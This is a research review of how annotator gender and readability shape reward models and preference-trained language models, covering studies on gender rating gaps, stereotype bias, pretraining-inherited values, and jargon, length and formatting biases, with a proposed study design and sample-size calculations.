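In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) examined how annotators' ratings affect the behaviour of models trained on them. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Based on the pronouns they gave, 549 were women, 510 were men and 18 used they/them. Each annotator rated five responses, using a five-point scale to show how far they agreed that each one was toxic, stereotypically biased, emotionally aware, sensitive and helpful. This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 responses.

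The team chose prompts that contained gender-related words. One asked why Australian women were "so aggressive and stupid". To show annotators both offensive and considerate text, the team generated responses with an open model without safety filtering and sometimes told it to answer as a believer in patriarchy or as an empathetic person. Women and men annotated responses from the same pool, which removes the difference in topics that complicates PRISM.

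Ali and colleagues report that men rated responses as 18% less toxic and 20.9% less stereotypically biased than women did. The supplement shows that these percentages are differences in odds, not in ratings. For the regression, the team reduced the five-point scale to disagree, neutral and agree. The odds ratio of 0.821 for toxicity means a man's odds of giving a higher rating were about 18% lower than an otherwise similar woman's. The last column of the table converts each odds ratio into the share of men who would agree with the statement if 40% of women did.

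| The response is... | Odds ratio, men against women | p | Men who agree, if 40% of women do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 0.821 | 0.002 | 35% |
| Stereotypically biased | 0.791 | < 0.001 | 35% |
| Helpful | 1.071 | 0.35 | 42% |
| Sensitive | 1.072 | 0.29 | 42% |
| Emotionally aware | 1.012 | 0.86 | 40% |

A gap described as 18% therefore amounts to about five percentage points. It is fairly well established, because the regression gives each annotator a separate baseline, which the original POPQUORN analysis did not, and because both significant results would remain significant after correction for all the study's gender comparisons. For helpfulness, the data are consistent with anything from 7% lower to 24% higher odds for men, which rules out a large difference.

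This matches the pattern in text labelling, where women and men differed most often over toxicity. These prompts were about gender and many of the responses were offensive, so the gap may be smaller on everyday prompts.

### Training on one gender's ratings

Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train separate versions of seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on toxicity ratings from women only and on an equal number from men only. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the toxicity of the resulting text from 0 to 1. Across the seven models, the versions trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower than those trained on men's (p = 0.002), which implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.013 to 0.057 for the difference.

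For comparison, training on everyone's ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242 relative to the untrained models. Switching from men's to women's ratings changed toxicity by about a seventh as much and had no significant effect on how emotionally aware the text was (p = 0.86).

Each of the seven models appears in both groups, so differences between the original models cannot explain the result. General ability probably doesn't explain it either, because the two versions of each model scored within two percentage points of each other on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

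It is less clear why the versions differed. A uniform gap between women's and men's ratings would cancel out within each DPO pair. Men may instead have ranked some responses differently from women, or given both responses in a pair the same rating more often.

Chance is another possible explanation. All seven models learned from the same two sets of ratings, so they are not seven independent tests of whether women and men differ. Annotators of the same gender also disagreed a lot (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.38 within each gender), so even two random groups of women would supply somewhat different training data. The pairs may have added more noise. Each annotator saw only five of the 1,761 responses, so most pairs probably combined ratings from two different people, and one strict annotator could decide which response was "chosen".

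A control experiment could settle this by splitting the annotators at random and training a model on each half. If the two models were often 0.035 apart, the gender result would be little evidence that annotator gender affects the trained model.

Ali and colleagues scored the models' responses with GPT-4o-mini, which they checked against two human experts on 50 responses, finding 85% agreement. But GPT-4o-mini applies a single standard of toxicity, which may be closer to women's judgements than to men's. The result shows that the models behaved differently by that standard, but it doesn't show whether each group would prefer the model trained on its own ratings. Testing that would require women and men to judge the output of both models, as in the classifier study by Binns and colleagues.

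The experiment also used no separate reward model, and all seven language models were "uncensored" versions, with their safety training removed or weakened. Two scored about 24% on MMLU before training, which is no better than guessing among four options. Annotators' gender would have less room to make a difference in a commercial model that rarely writes toxic text.

### Averaging, voting and unanimity

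With alpha at 0.38, how developers combine conflicting ratings could matter more than who supplies them. Ali and colleagues compared five ways of combining toxicity ratings from the whole sample, with an average of about three ratings per response.

| Method | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings of each response | −0.229 |
| Take the most common rating | −0.158 |
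| Keep one annotator's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only responses with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. The 0.084 difference between the two methods is more than twice the difference between women's and men's ratings.

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that developers should preserve it, but their result for averaging complicates this. Averaging removes disagreement from the data by giving each response a single number, yet it worked almost as well as keeping all the individual ratings, with about a third as many labels. The benefit seems to have come from using all the ratings, whether or not the training data still showed who disagreed.

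Majority voting uses less of that information. If three annotators rate a response 1, 2 and 5, there is no majority. The team broke such ties at random, so the label could be any of the three, whereas the average is 2.67, which rounds to 3. Ties must have been common with three annotators and five possible ratings, which would explain why voting did barely better than keeping one person's rating.

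The poor result for unanimous ratings may be due to the small amount of data rather than the lack of disagreement. Annotators agreed completely on only about 15% of responses, which left roughly 260 to learn from.

### Do reward models agree more with one gender?

Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, tested nine public reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, instead of training new ones for each group. Whenever a PRISM user had rated two answers to the same message, the team checked whether the reward model's scores put them in the same order. A group's agreement rate is the share of its pairs for which the order matched. For each trait, Li and colleagues report the largest gap in agreement between any two groups.

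The PRISM survey asked users to score how much various qualities of an AI response mattered to them. Women, men and non-binary people scored the importance of safety differently (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁶), and no other user trait was as clearly related to that score.

Agreement with the reward models varied little by gender. The largest gap between genders ranged from 0.8 to 5.6 percentage points across the nine models, compared with 7.8 to 16.1 points for religion. Li and colleagues suggest that preference datasets may have a fairly even mix of women and men but an uneven mix of nationalities and religions. They could not check this because the datasets behind the reward models do not record who made each choice.

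However, the largest gap is a poor basis for comparing traits, because it grows with the number of groups and with noise in the smallest ones. The audit has ten religious groups, including one of five Hindu users and one of three Sikh users. It has only three gender groups, made up of 677 women, 697 men and 20 non-binary people.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a reward model agrees with everyone exactly 60% of the time, and each user supplies 50 independent pairs. The standard error of a group's agreement rate is then

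√(0.6 × 0.4 / (50 × number of users))

This is 0.3 percentage points for women, 1.5 for non-binary people and 4.0 for Sikh users. The last column of this table shows the gaps that chance alone would produce if no group differed from any other.

| Trait | Groups | Users in smallest group | Largest gap, average of nine models | Largest gap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 3 | 20 | 2.5 points | 1.4 points |
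| Age | 6 | 95 | 3.7 points | 1.3 points |
| Education | 8 | 3 | 4.4 points | 4.8 points |
| Religion | 10 | 3 | 11.6 points | 6.9 points |

Small groups clearly inflate the gaps. Chance could account for more than half of the religion gap and all of the education gap. The age gap is smaller than the education gap, but there is better evidence that it is real because all the age groups are large.

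The chance figures are probably too low, since one user's choices are not really independent. Averaging over nine reward models does not help much, because all nine used data from the same three Sikh users.

Chance explains more than half of the average gap between gender groups, and much of the rest could come from the 20 non-binary users. If only women and men were compared, chance would produce a gap of about 0.3 points. The largest-gap measure does not isolate the difference between women and men, so it cannot show how far the reward models favour women's or men's choices.

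Li and colleagues also tested whether agreement depended on gender. The result was significant at the 5% level for four of the nine reward models, but only one, a Tulu model with a gap of 5.6 points, would remain significant after correcting for nine tests. Even that result should be read cautiously, because the test treats all of a user's pairs as independent.

### Gender stereotypes in reward models

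A reward model could agree equally with women and men and still be biased in how it scores gendered content. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) looked for such biases in 27 models. Sixteen were dedicated reward models, and the other 11 were language models, mostly trained with DPO, whose probabilities imply a reward.

One test used WinoGender, the set of sentences about occupations that OpenAI had used to test InstructGPT. Each model received the start of a sentence, such as "The technician told the customer that", and scored continuations that differed only in their pronoun. The table shows how often five leading reward models scored the female version higher than the male one, over 240 pairs.

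| Reward model | Built on | Female version scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-8B | Llama 3.1 | 27% |
| INF-ORM-70B | Llama 3.1 | 47% |
| ArmoRM-8B | Llama 3 | 51% |
| InternLM2-7B | InternLM2 | 60% |
| Eurus-RM-7B | Mistral | 65% |

The results for INF-ORM and ArmoRM are compatible with no preference. Of the 16 dedicated reward models, six leaned male, four leaned female and six showed no clear direction.

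If a bias shared by most annotators had caused these preferences, the models should lean the same way more often. Skywork-8B and INF-ORM-70B differed by 20 percentage points, even though they were built on the same family of language models and trained on largely the same comparisons. INF-ORM's training data came from the Skywork data, with a weight GPT-4o had added to each pair for how much better the chosen response was. Ghazaryan and Dönmez conclude that the direction of a model's preference depends largely on the individual training run.

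The result also depends on the wording of the test. Adding the instruction to complete the sentence changed between 9% and 32% of the individual verdicts, and Skywork-8B scored the female version higher in 39% of cases, up from 27%.

Results were more consistent on a second test, StereoSet, which offers two plausible continuations of a sentence, one that fits a stereotype and one that contradicts it. On the 242 pairs about gender, 12 of the 16 reward models significantly favoured the stereotype, and none significantly favoured its opposite. ArmoRM-8B favoured the stereotype in about 67% of pairs, the most of the five leading models, although it was almost perfectly balanced on WinoGender. A model can therefore treat "he" and "she" alike and still favour stereotypes about women and men.

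Among the dedicated reward models, scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, did not correlate significantly with avoiding gender stereotypes, but they did correlate with avoiding stereotypes about race and religion.

The preference for gender stereotypes is common enough to suggest a shared cause. One possible cause is the annotators, if women and men share a bias towards stereotypical text. Another is the pretraining text, where stereotypical sentences may be more common.

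The language models trained with DPO had preferences close to zero on gender stereotypes, which weakly supports the second explanation. The implied reward of such a model is the change in a response's log-probability since the start of DPO training, so it subtracts whatever the model already favoured. If the stereotypes came mainly from earlier training, they would largely disappear from this measure. But these models also differ from the dedicated reward models in age, data and quality, so the comparison is only suggestive.

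### What reward models inherit from pretraining

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict vast amounts of text, before it sees any human comparisons. A reward model usually starts as a copy of such a model, so it may keep some of the original's tendencies. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* with values that psychologists call agency and communion. Agency concerns individual goals (with words such as "freedom" and "success"), and communion concerns relationships (with words such as "love" and "friends").

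Christian and colleagues gave ten leading reward models 54 versions of a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and compared how the models scored possible answers. Half of the versions asked for the worst thing instead. For the positive questions, models built on Meta's Llama ranked agency words higher than models built on Google's Gemma did, while the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the negative questions. The differences were moderate (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43).

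The original language models already differed in the same way. To compare them, the team ran the formula that links rewards to changes in odds in reverse. They treated Gemma as the starting model and Llama as the result, and asked which reward would have produced the change. Very rare words would dominate a simple ratio of probabilities, so Christian and colleagues weighted each word by its average probability in the two models:

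score = (p + q) / 2 × ln(q / p)

The score compares a word's probability in Gemma (p) with its probability in Llama (q). When two small models were compared on the question about the greatest thing, "Freedom" scored highest of more than 85,000 possible answers, at 0.50. "Love" scored second lowest, at −0.39, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama model with a Gemma model, with models ranging from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

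The strongest evidence comes from new reward models that the team trained from Llama and Gemma with identical comparisons and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the Llama and Gemma models was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. With a second dataset, removing most of the gap took about 100,000 comparisons. A model built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from the other two after the same number.

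Reward models trained on the same annotators' preferences can still differ in their gender gaps, which weakens any attempt to infer who labelled a dataset from the values of a finished model. In Li and colleagues' audit, two reward models came from the same developers and used the same preference dataset, but one was built on Llama and the other on Gemma. Their largest gender gaps in agreement were 1.1 and 4.6 points. Because the annotators were the same, the difference must have another source, which could be the models they were built on, other details of training or chance.

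The experiments suggest that annotators still matter, since more comparisons brought the Llama and Gemma models closer together, but they did not test gender. Agency and communion are linked to gender stereotypes. Earlier research on academic recommendation letters, which Christian and colleagues cite, found that writers described women as more communal and less agentic than men. A reward model that favours communion words might therefore favour the way people tend to describe women, but nobody has checked whether the Llama and Gemma models differ in this respect.

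### Non-binary people

These studies include too few non-binary people for firm conclusions about their judgements. In the study by Ali and colleagues, the 18 annotators who used they/them pronouns gave somewhat lower ratings than women on all five qualities, but no difference was significant. The team did not train a separate model on these annotators' ratings.

There is some evidence that reward models give lower scores to text written from a non-binary perspective. Li and colleagues asked language models such as GPT-4o to answer controversial questions in at most 50 words while imagining that they belonged to a particular group. The average reward was −5.47 for answers written as a woman, −5.57 for those written as a man and −6.02 for those written as a non-binary person (p = 0.03). If these scores follow the Bradley-Terry scale, the female version would win about 63% of comparisons with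 the non-binary version, a gap of 0.55, and about 52% of comparisons with the male version.

This may be a gendered-content bias, but it isn't evidence of how non-binary annotators judge. GPT-4o invented the answers, so they may not reflect views that non-binary people hold. It may also have written them in a more hesitant or more political style, and the reward model may have scored them lower for that. A better test would use answers written by non-binary people, or pairs of answers that differ only in the writer's stated identity.

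WinoGender also includes versions of each sentence with "they". Eurus-RM-7B scored "they" above "she" in 83% of pairs and above "he" in 86%. Skywork-8B and INF-ORM-70B scored "they" above "she" more often than above "he". In these sentences, though, "they" refers to a technician or customer whose gender is unknown. A high score may reflect a preference for wording that avoids guessing gender, and a reward model with that preference could still give low scores to text about openly non-binary people.

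## Do reward models favour readable text?

Reward models do not generally favour easy text. They give high scores to lists and bold type, which people also like, but some also favour technical jargon over plain wording when people do not. Reward models therefore learn people's preference for clear layout, and training can strengthen it. They seem to learn a distorted version of the preference for plain wording, which length and apparent expertise can outweigh. Finished language models often write harder text than people do, but no published study appears to have measured the readability of a model's text immediately before and after preference training.

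### Plain wording against jargon

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, compared people's choices with reward models' scores on pairs of responses that differed mainly in one feature: length, list structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. To make a jargon pair, they had GPT-4o answer a question from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. GPT-4o then rewrote its answer in specialist terms, and rewrote that version in everyday language. They compared the two rewrites, rather than using the original answer, so that any quirks introduced by rewriting would appear in both.

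The paper illustrates this with a question about the benefits of exercise. The plain version is "Exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight." In the jargon version, physical activity "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis" and "promotes adipocyte lipolysis". The plain sentence scores about 57 on Flesch Reading Ease and the jargon one about −90, far below the usual range.

For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of responses, and the majority decided which response was better. The annotators for jargon were fluent English speakers in the United States and the United Kingdom who had passed a recruitment platform's test for AI work. The team compared the annotators' verdicts with the scores of four reward models trained on the Skywork dataset.

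On jargon, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in more than half of the pairs, and they chose the jargon version much more often than people did. Some disagreement is unavoidable with only three human judgements per pair. If 60% of people preferred the plain version of each answer, a majority of three would choose it only 65% of the time, so a reward model that always picked the plain version would still disagree with the majority on 35% of pairs. But choosing at random would produce disagreement on 50% of pairs, so noise in the human judgements cannot easily explain a higher rate.

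Two details of the method may exaggerate the gap. People could call a tie, which the paper's formula counts as not preferring the jargon version, while a reward model almost always scores one response higher. GPT-4o's instructions for the jargon pairs did not mention length. In the exercise example, the jargon sentence has 16 words and the plain one has nine, so the reward models may have been responding partly to length. With 100 pairs, the disagreement rate has a standard error of about five percentage points.

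### Vague answers can be easy to read

The reward models also disagreed with people on more than half of the vagueness pairs, too often favouring the vague version. In these pairs, the vague version can be easier to read. In the exercise example, the specific answer explains that exercise reduces visceral fat and so lowers inflammation, while the vague one lists general benefits such as better health and well-being. The vague answer scores about 26 on Flesch Reading Ease, compared with −23 for the first sentence of the specific one.

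Reward models may favour both altered versions because they give an impression of knowledge. Jargon suggests expertise, and GPT-4o's instructions for the vague answers asked for an overview that "sounds comprehensive". A researcher who measured only word and sentence length could instead conclude from the jargon pairs that the models favour hard text, and from the vagueness pairs that they favour easy text.

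The human judgements in the vagueness comparison are weaker evidence, however. Three of the paper's authors judged these pairs, because many of the questions required knowledge of language-processing research. They knew what the study was testing, and people who knew less about the subject might have minded vagueness less.

Reward models agreed with people much more closely on structure. The preference models in the study favoured the more structured version in 89.5% of pairs, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of pairs. The reward models favoured flattery slightly less often than people did, whereas language models acting as judges chose the flattering version about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

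### Where a preference for jargon could come from

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 pairs from the Skywork training data. When only one response in a pair contained jargon, it was labelled as preferred 54.4% of the time. When only one was a list, the list was labelled as preferred 65.5% of the time.

The labels favour jargon in only 54.4% of pairs, equivalent to a reward gap of 0.18. But the test of reward models can make a small gap look large because it records only which response scores higher. A reward model that had learned this preference exactly would favour jargon in every pair if nothing else affected its scores. Reinforcement learning with a KL coefficient of 0.1 would also amplify the preference, raising the share of jargon answers from 50% to 85% at the optimum.

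Annotators may also have chosen responses with jargon for the accurate detail that came with it, so the labels do not prove that they liked the jargon itself. A reward model trained on such choices can learn to reward the terms even when they add nothing. The controlled pairs support this explanation, because jargon correlated more weakly with human choices there than in the training data. In the controlled pairs, the altered trait had an average correlation across all five features of −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices.

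The results may still be consistent with those of Hosking and colleagues, whose annotators rated complex responses slightly higher. That study's simple responses were written as if for a child, whereas the plain versions here were written for adults without specialist knowledge.

Reward models may also favour familiar text. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether they give higher scores to text that is more predictable to one language model than to others. This relative predictability accounted for about 1% of the variation in reward rankings on average, and 4–16% for individual models. The measure subtracts how predictable the text is to the other models, so it captures one model's style rather than general ease of reading. Reward models might therefore still favour generally predictable text. In the eye-tracking study by Gruteke Klein and colleagues, general predictability was usually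 the best guide to reading ease.

### How length can pass for readability

Length bias is a tendency to score longer responses higher whether or not the extra text helps. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists it alongside biases towards bold text, exclamation marks, multiple paragraphs and words repeated from the prompt. In the pairs built by Bharadwaj and colleagues, preference models favoured the padded version 60.1% of the time.

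People choose longer responses too. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in almost 50,000 human choices from Chatbot Arena, the preferred responses averaged 192 words and the others 160. In a separate dataset judged by GPT-4, the averages were 325 and 239. These figures do not show that length caused the choices, since better models may write more.

Length can create a false readability effect in either direction. Suppose a reward model adds 0.005 points for each word and ignores readability. If the harder of two responses is usually 40 words longer, it scores 0.2 points higher, and the model predicts that 55% of people will choose it. A researcher who measured readability but not length would conclude that the model favours difficult text. Researchers could easily make this mistake with the GPT-4 explanations analysed by Belem and colleagues, in which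 length and difficulty tended to rise together. The team suggests that the longer explanations contained more of the detail and specificity that experts value.

Simplifying a text can also make it longer. Replacing "hypertension" with "high blood pressure" adds two words, and explaining a technical term may add a sentence. If easier responses are longer for this reason, a reward model's bias towards longer responses will look like a preference for readable text.

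Researchers are still concerned about length bias. *BiasReducer* (2026) includes a test with 1,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena in which people chose the shorter or less heavily formatted text. A reward model cannot get these pairs right just by favouring length and formatting.

### Lists and bold text

The Flesch formula ignores layout, which is also part of readability. Putting an answer's key words in bold doesn't change its words or sentences, but it may help a reader find the main points. People seem to like such formatting, at least in moderation. In the Chatbot Arena data, 39% of preferred responses contained a list, compared with 32% of the others, and 7.6% contained bold text, compared with 4.5%.

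Formatting can outweigh content when GPT-4 judges answers. In one example, Zhang and colleagues showed it two correct solutions to a geometry problem, and it chose the more rigorous one. After they bolded parts of the other solution, GPT-4 chose that one instead. They attribute the reversal solely to readability.

To see how little data can create such a bias, they removed all responses with bold text or lists from a dataset of comparisons. They then added a few pairs of responses that differed only in this formatting, with the formatted one marked as preferred. The table shows how often the resulting reward models favoured the formatted version in 200 otherwise identical pairs.

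| Pairs added to the training data | Bold version favoured | List version favoured |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

Less than 1% of the data was enough because the added pairs were the only examples with the formatting in question, and all of them favoured it. In ordinary data, where responses with lists are common and sometimes rejected, the same number of pairs would probably have much less effect. The result also does not apply directly to difficult wording, which varies in almost every pair.

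Zhang and colleagues then tested how these biases affect a language model's responses. The effect was moderate with best-of-N, which keeps the candidate response with the highest reward. With a reward model trained to favour both bold text and lists, increasing the number of candidates from one to 256 raised the share of chosen responses with bold text from 42.8% to 51.9% and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%.

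Training had a larger effect on a model that had seldom used bold text. In ordinary, or offline, DPO, the researchers collected all the model's responses before training and used the reward model to pick the best and worst for each prompt. In iterative DPO, they did this in three rounds, each with new responses from the updated model. They also tried PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that scores new responses throughout training. The last two rows of the table show models that other teams trained from the same starting point.

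| Model | Responses with bold text | Responses with lists |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.4% | 27.0% |
| Offline DPO, biased reward model | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| PPO, biased reward model | 22.7% | 46.9% |
| Iterative DPO, biased reward model | 26.9% | 55.6% |
| Another team's iterative DPO | 41.5% | 48.7% |
| Another team's PPO | 7.9% | 57.4% |

Iterative DPO amplified the bias towards formatting more than offline DPO did, because each round started from a model that already used more formatting. One round on 20,000 prompts made the model about as biased as offline DPO did with 60,000.

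Zhang and colleagues had not added any biased pairs to the data behind the other teams' models, yet one of those models used bold text more often than any that Zhang and colleagues trained. Ordinary preference data can evidently produce as much formatting as deliberately biased data. Part of the increase in their experiment might therefore have occurred with an unaltered reward model. In a related test, DPO with their baseline reward model also increased formatting.

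### Do finished models write more readably?

In *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o's answers based on retrieved documents were harder to read than people's. They gave 34 paid writers and GPT-4o the same instructions and the same 20 passages for each of 301 topics, and asked for answers of about 250 words. The human answers centred on a Flesch score of about 50, as did the documents they cited, while GPT-4o's centred just above 20. This is the opposite of what might be expected if preference training passed on a liking for easy words.

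Some of this gap may arise because the researchers scored each stretch of text between citations separately, and the human writers cited sources more often, so their stretches were shorter. But ten extra words per sentence would lower the Flesch score by only about 10 points, so GPT-4o probably used longer words as well.

Readers still preferred GPT-4o's answers. On 65 of the topics, 420 people compared pairs of responses, and the researchers turned their choices into grades from 1 to 6. GPT-4o averaged 4.2 for overall quality and 3.9 for being easy to follow, compared with 2.8 and 3.1 for the human writers. GPT-4o's answers were slightly shorter, so greater length cannot explain the preference. Layout made a large difference to how easy answers were to follow, with bulleted answers averaging 4.8, essays 2.9 and news-style answers 2.8.

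In *Can "AI" be a Doctor?*, Barone, Di Serio and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch in medicine. They compared models' answers with expert-written answers from US government health websites, and asked patients to rate how easy each version was to understand. In the empathy prompt used for the last two rows, they asked for emotional awareness and a patient-centred tone. A higher Flesch–Kincaid grade means harder text.

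| Source of the answers | Flesch–Kincaid grade | Patients' comprehension rating |
|---|---|---|
| Medical experts | 11.5 | 2.1 |
| Mixtral | 12.9 | 4.1 |
| Med-PaLM | 13.1 | 4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.3 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5 | 16.9 | 3.2 |
| Mixtral, empathy prompt | 11.9 | 4.7 |
| GPT-5, empathy prompt | 10.0 | 3.5 |

Patients found GPT-5's answers easier to understand than the experts', although the readability formula placed them more than five school grades higher in difficulty. They may have been responding to organisation or to tone, which they also tended to rate higher in the models' answers. The empathy prompt lowered the reading level of GPT-5's text by almost seven grades but raised its comprehension rating by only 0.3.

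Barone and colleagues conclude that readability is not an intrinsic property of language models' output. Mixtral and Med-PaLM wrote at about the experts' level. GPT-5 and Claude wrote harder text by default, but wrote more simply when prompted to.

Neither study isolates the effect of preference training. Both compare human writing with text from finished models, whose style also depends on their pretraining text, the example answers they learned to imitate and the prompt. Mixtral and GPT-5 differ in all of these respects, so the gap between them could have many causes. A direct test would compare the same model's answers to the same prompts just before and just after preference training.

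### Before and after preference training

Most of the closest comparisons are between a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and a version trained to follow instructions, usually through both example answers and preference training. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) found that base models matched the style of human writing best, with a Llama 3.1 base model first overall. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) summarises an earlier study with a similar result, in which instruction-trained models used nominalisations, such as "the reduction of" in place of "reducing", 1.5 to 2 times as often as people. Such nouns tend to make text denser.

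But some stylistic habits appear before any preference training. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) measured 24 stylistic features in 13 models and found that an average of 19.9 differed from the human baseline by more than 10%. Base models also differed on many features. All 13 models began too many sentences with "However". The study counts how many features differ, so it does not establish whether the trained models' text is harder to read.

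In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) tried to connect a change in vocabulary to human choices. They had the base and instruction-trained versions of a small Llama 3.2 model continue almost 10,000 medical abstracts. The trained version used "underscore" as a verb 125 times per million words, compared with about four for the base version. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51 per million, but the base version used the word only about once, so the reported increase of over 8,000% is very imprecise.

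They then tested whether people like such words. From many abstracts written by the trained model, they selected 30 pairs. The two versions in each pair had similar content and length, but one contained many more of the words that had become common. Most participants were from Africa, because AI companies often recruit annotators in the Global South. Participants chose the version with more of these words in 52.4% of 4,039 comparisons. If the choices were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 51% to 54%.

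The preference is small, equivalent to a reward gap of 0.10, but the finding is one of the few that link human choices to a specific change in a model's vocabulary. Many of the words are long or formal, such as "generalizability" and "necessitate", so the preference may be for text that sounds academic. Juzek and Ward did not measure readability. They consider preference training the most plausible cause of the new vocabulary, but the two Llama versions also differ in instruction and safety training, and the experiment cannot rule those out as causes.

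Training a model on preferences alone can make its text harder to read than it needs to be. In *Unified Preference Optimization* (2024), a Llama model trained only on preferences wrote at an average grade level of 9.2. When the researchers also rewarded an appropriate reading level, the average fell to 7.0. GPT-4 judged the easier responses at least as good overall, with a score of 47.1 compared with 41.8.

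## How can these effects be measured and corrected?

A single study could measure both effects if women and men judged the same pairs of responses and some of those pairs differed only in readability. Detecting a gap of three percentage points would take a few hundred people of each gender. Developers have several ways to correct a bias, but most reduce accuracy or require data about annotators, and researchers have seldom tested them on annotator gender or readability. A correction makes sense only if the difference is an error rather than a view that deserves weight.

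### Separating gender from readability

In a study with fixed pairs, researchers choose the prompts and responses, and equal numbers of women and men judge the same pairs. This removes the differences in topic that complicated PRISM. To isolate the effect of readability, researchers have a language model rewrite each response once in easier language and once in harder language, at the same length, and annotators compare the two rewrites. Experts check that both versions make the same claims, a step that Trott and Rivière left out. A separate group of readers checks that the easier version is easier to read.

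Annotators report their gender, first language, education and knowledge of the subject, and take a short reading test. The researchers randomise which version appears first. They also show each annotator about 5% of the pairs again in a later session to measure how much of the disagreement is random noise.

If p is the probability that an annotator chooses the easier version, the regression is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ × woman + β₂ × non-binary + β₃ × reading score + β₄ × length difference + β₅ × easier version first + a + b + c × woman

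The coefficient β₁ is the difference between women and men with the same reading score. As in the POPQUORN reanalysis, a is a baseline for each annotator and b is a baseline for each pair. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) uses the same two baselines for ratings of dialogues. The last term, c, lets the difference between women and men vary from pair to pair.

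Without c, gaps in opposite directions could cancel out and go unnoticed. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) found such a pattern by comparing judgements of written responses with judgements of the same responses read aloud. On average, hearing the responses did not shift preferences towards either one (p = 0.458). But the model fitted significantly better when the effect could vary by prompt, because audio strengthened preferences on some prompts and weakened them on others.

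The same regression works for ordinary pairs only if p is always the probability of choosing the response with a particular feature, such as the longer or the more cautious one. If p were the probability of choosing the response on the left, β₁ would show only whether women choose the left side more often.

### How many people would it take?

Suppose 51.5% of women and 48.5% of men choose the easier version. In the regression, this gap would be a β₁ of about 0.12. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level, the researchers need this many independent judgements from each gender:

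n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.515 × 0.485 + 0.485 × 0.515) / 0.03² ≈ 4,350

One person's judgements are not independent, since some people consistently prefer easier text. The clustering correction described earlier therefore applies, with each person as a cluster. It multiplies n by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of judgements per person and ρ is their correlation. The table shows the number of people needed from each gender, rounded to the nearest ten. The percentage points in the headings are the standard deviation of people's rates of choosing the easier version.

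| Judgements per person | ρ = 0.02 (7 points) | ρ = 0.05 (11 points) | ρ = 0.10 (16 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,350 | 4,350 | 4,350 |
| 20 | 300 | 420 | 630 |
| 50 | 170 | 300 | 510 |
| 100 | 130 | 260 | 470 |

Asking each person for more judgements soon stops helping. At ρ = 0.05, the study needs at least 220 people of each gender, however many judgements each person makes. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) likewise found that statistical power depends on the total number of annotators once the analysis accounts for individuals.

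The number of pairs also affects precision. If the gap between women and men varies across pairs with a standard deviation of 10 points, this variation alone gives a study with 100 pairs a standard error of one point, which is almost the entire allowable margin of error. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error falls to 0.3 points.

A reasonable design would therefore have 1,000 pairs and about 330 women and 330 men, each making 50 judgements. That comes to 33,000 judgements, or 33 per pair. At $0.50 per judgement, the price Ghafouri and colleagues use in a costing example, the total would be $16,500.

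Measuring effects for non-binary annotators requires recruiting them specifically. The study included only 20, so it could reliably detect differences from men of at least about 8.5 points, but not smaller ones.

### How many annotators make a reliable judgement?

Broukhim and colleagues measured how reliability grows with the number of annotators. They took 100 prompts from PRISM, each with two responses, and had 94 people in the United States rate the responses from 1 to 100. About half the people read the responses and the rest heard them in synthetic speech. Each response received about nine ratings in each form.

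The study used the intraclass correlation, which is the share of variation in ratings that comes from the responses rather than from the annotators or chance. For one annotator, it was 0.24 for text and 0.31 for audio. For the average of k annotators, it is

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where r is the reliability of one annotator. Three or four annotators bring the average to 0.5, which researchers conventionally call moderate. Nine bring it to 0.74 for text and 0.81 for audio, on either side of the usual threshold of 0.75 for good reliability. The difference between text and audio was not significant (p = 0.12).

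Good reliability therefore costs about nine times as much as a single label per pair. It means only that another panel of the same kind would give similar average ratings. Broukhim and colleagues found that readers' and listeners' average ratings favoured the same response on only 53 of the 100 prompts. Many of those pairs had close ratings, and the two groups agreed more often when the gap was larger.

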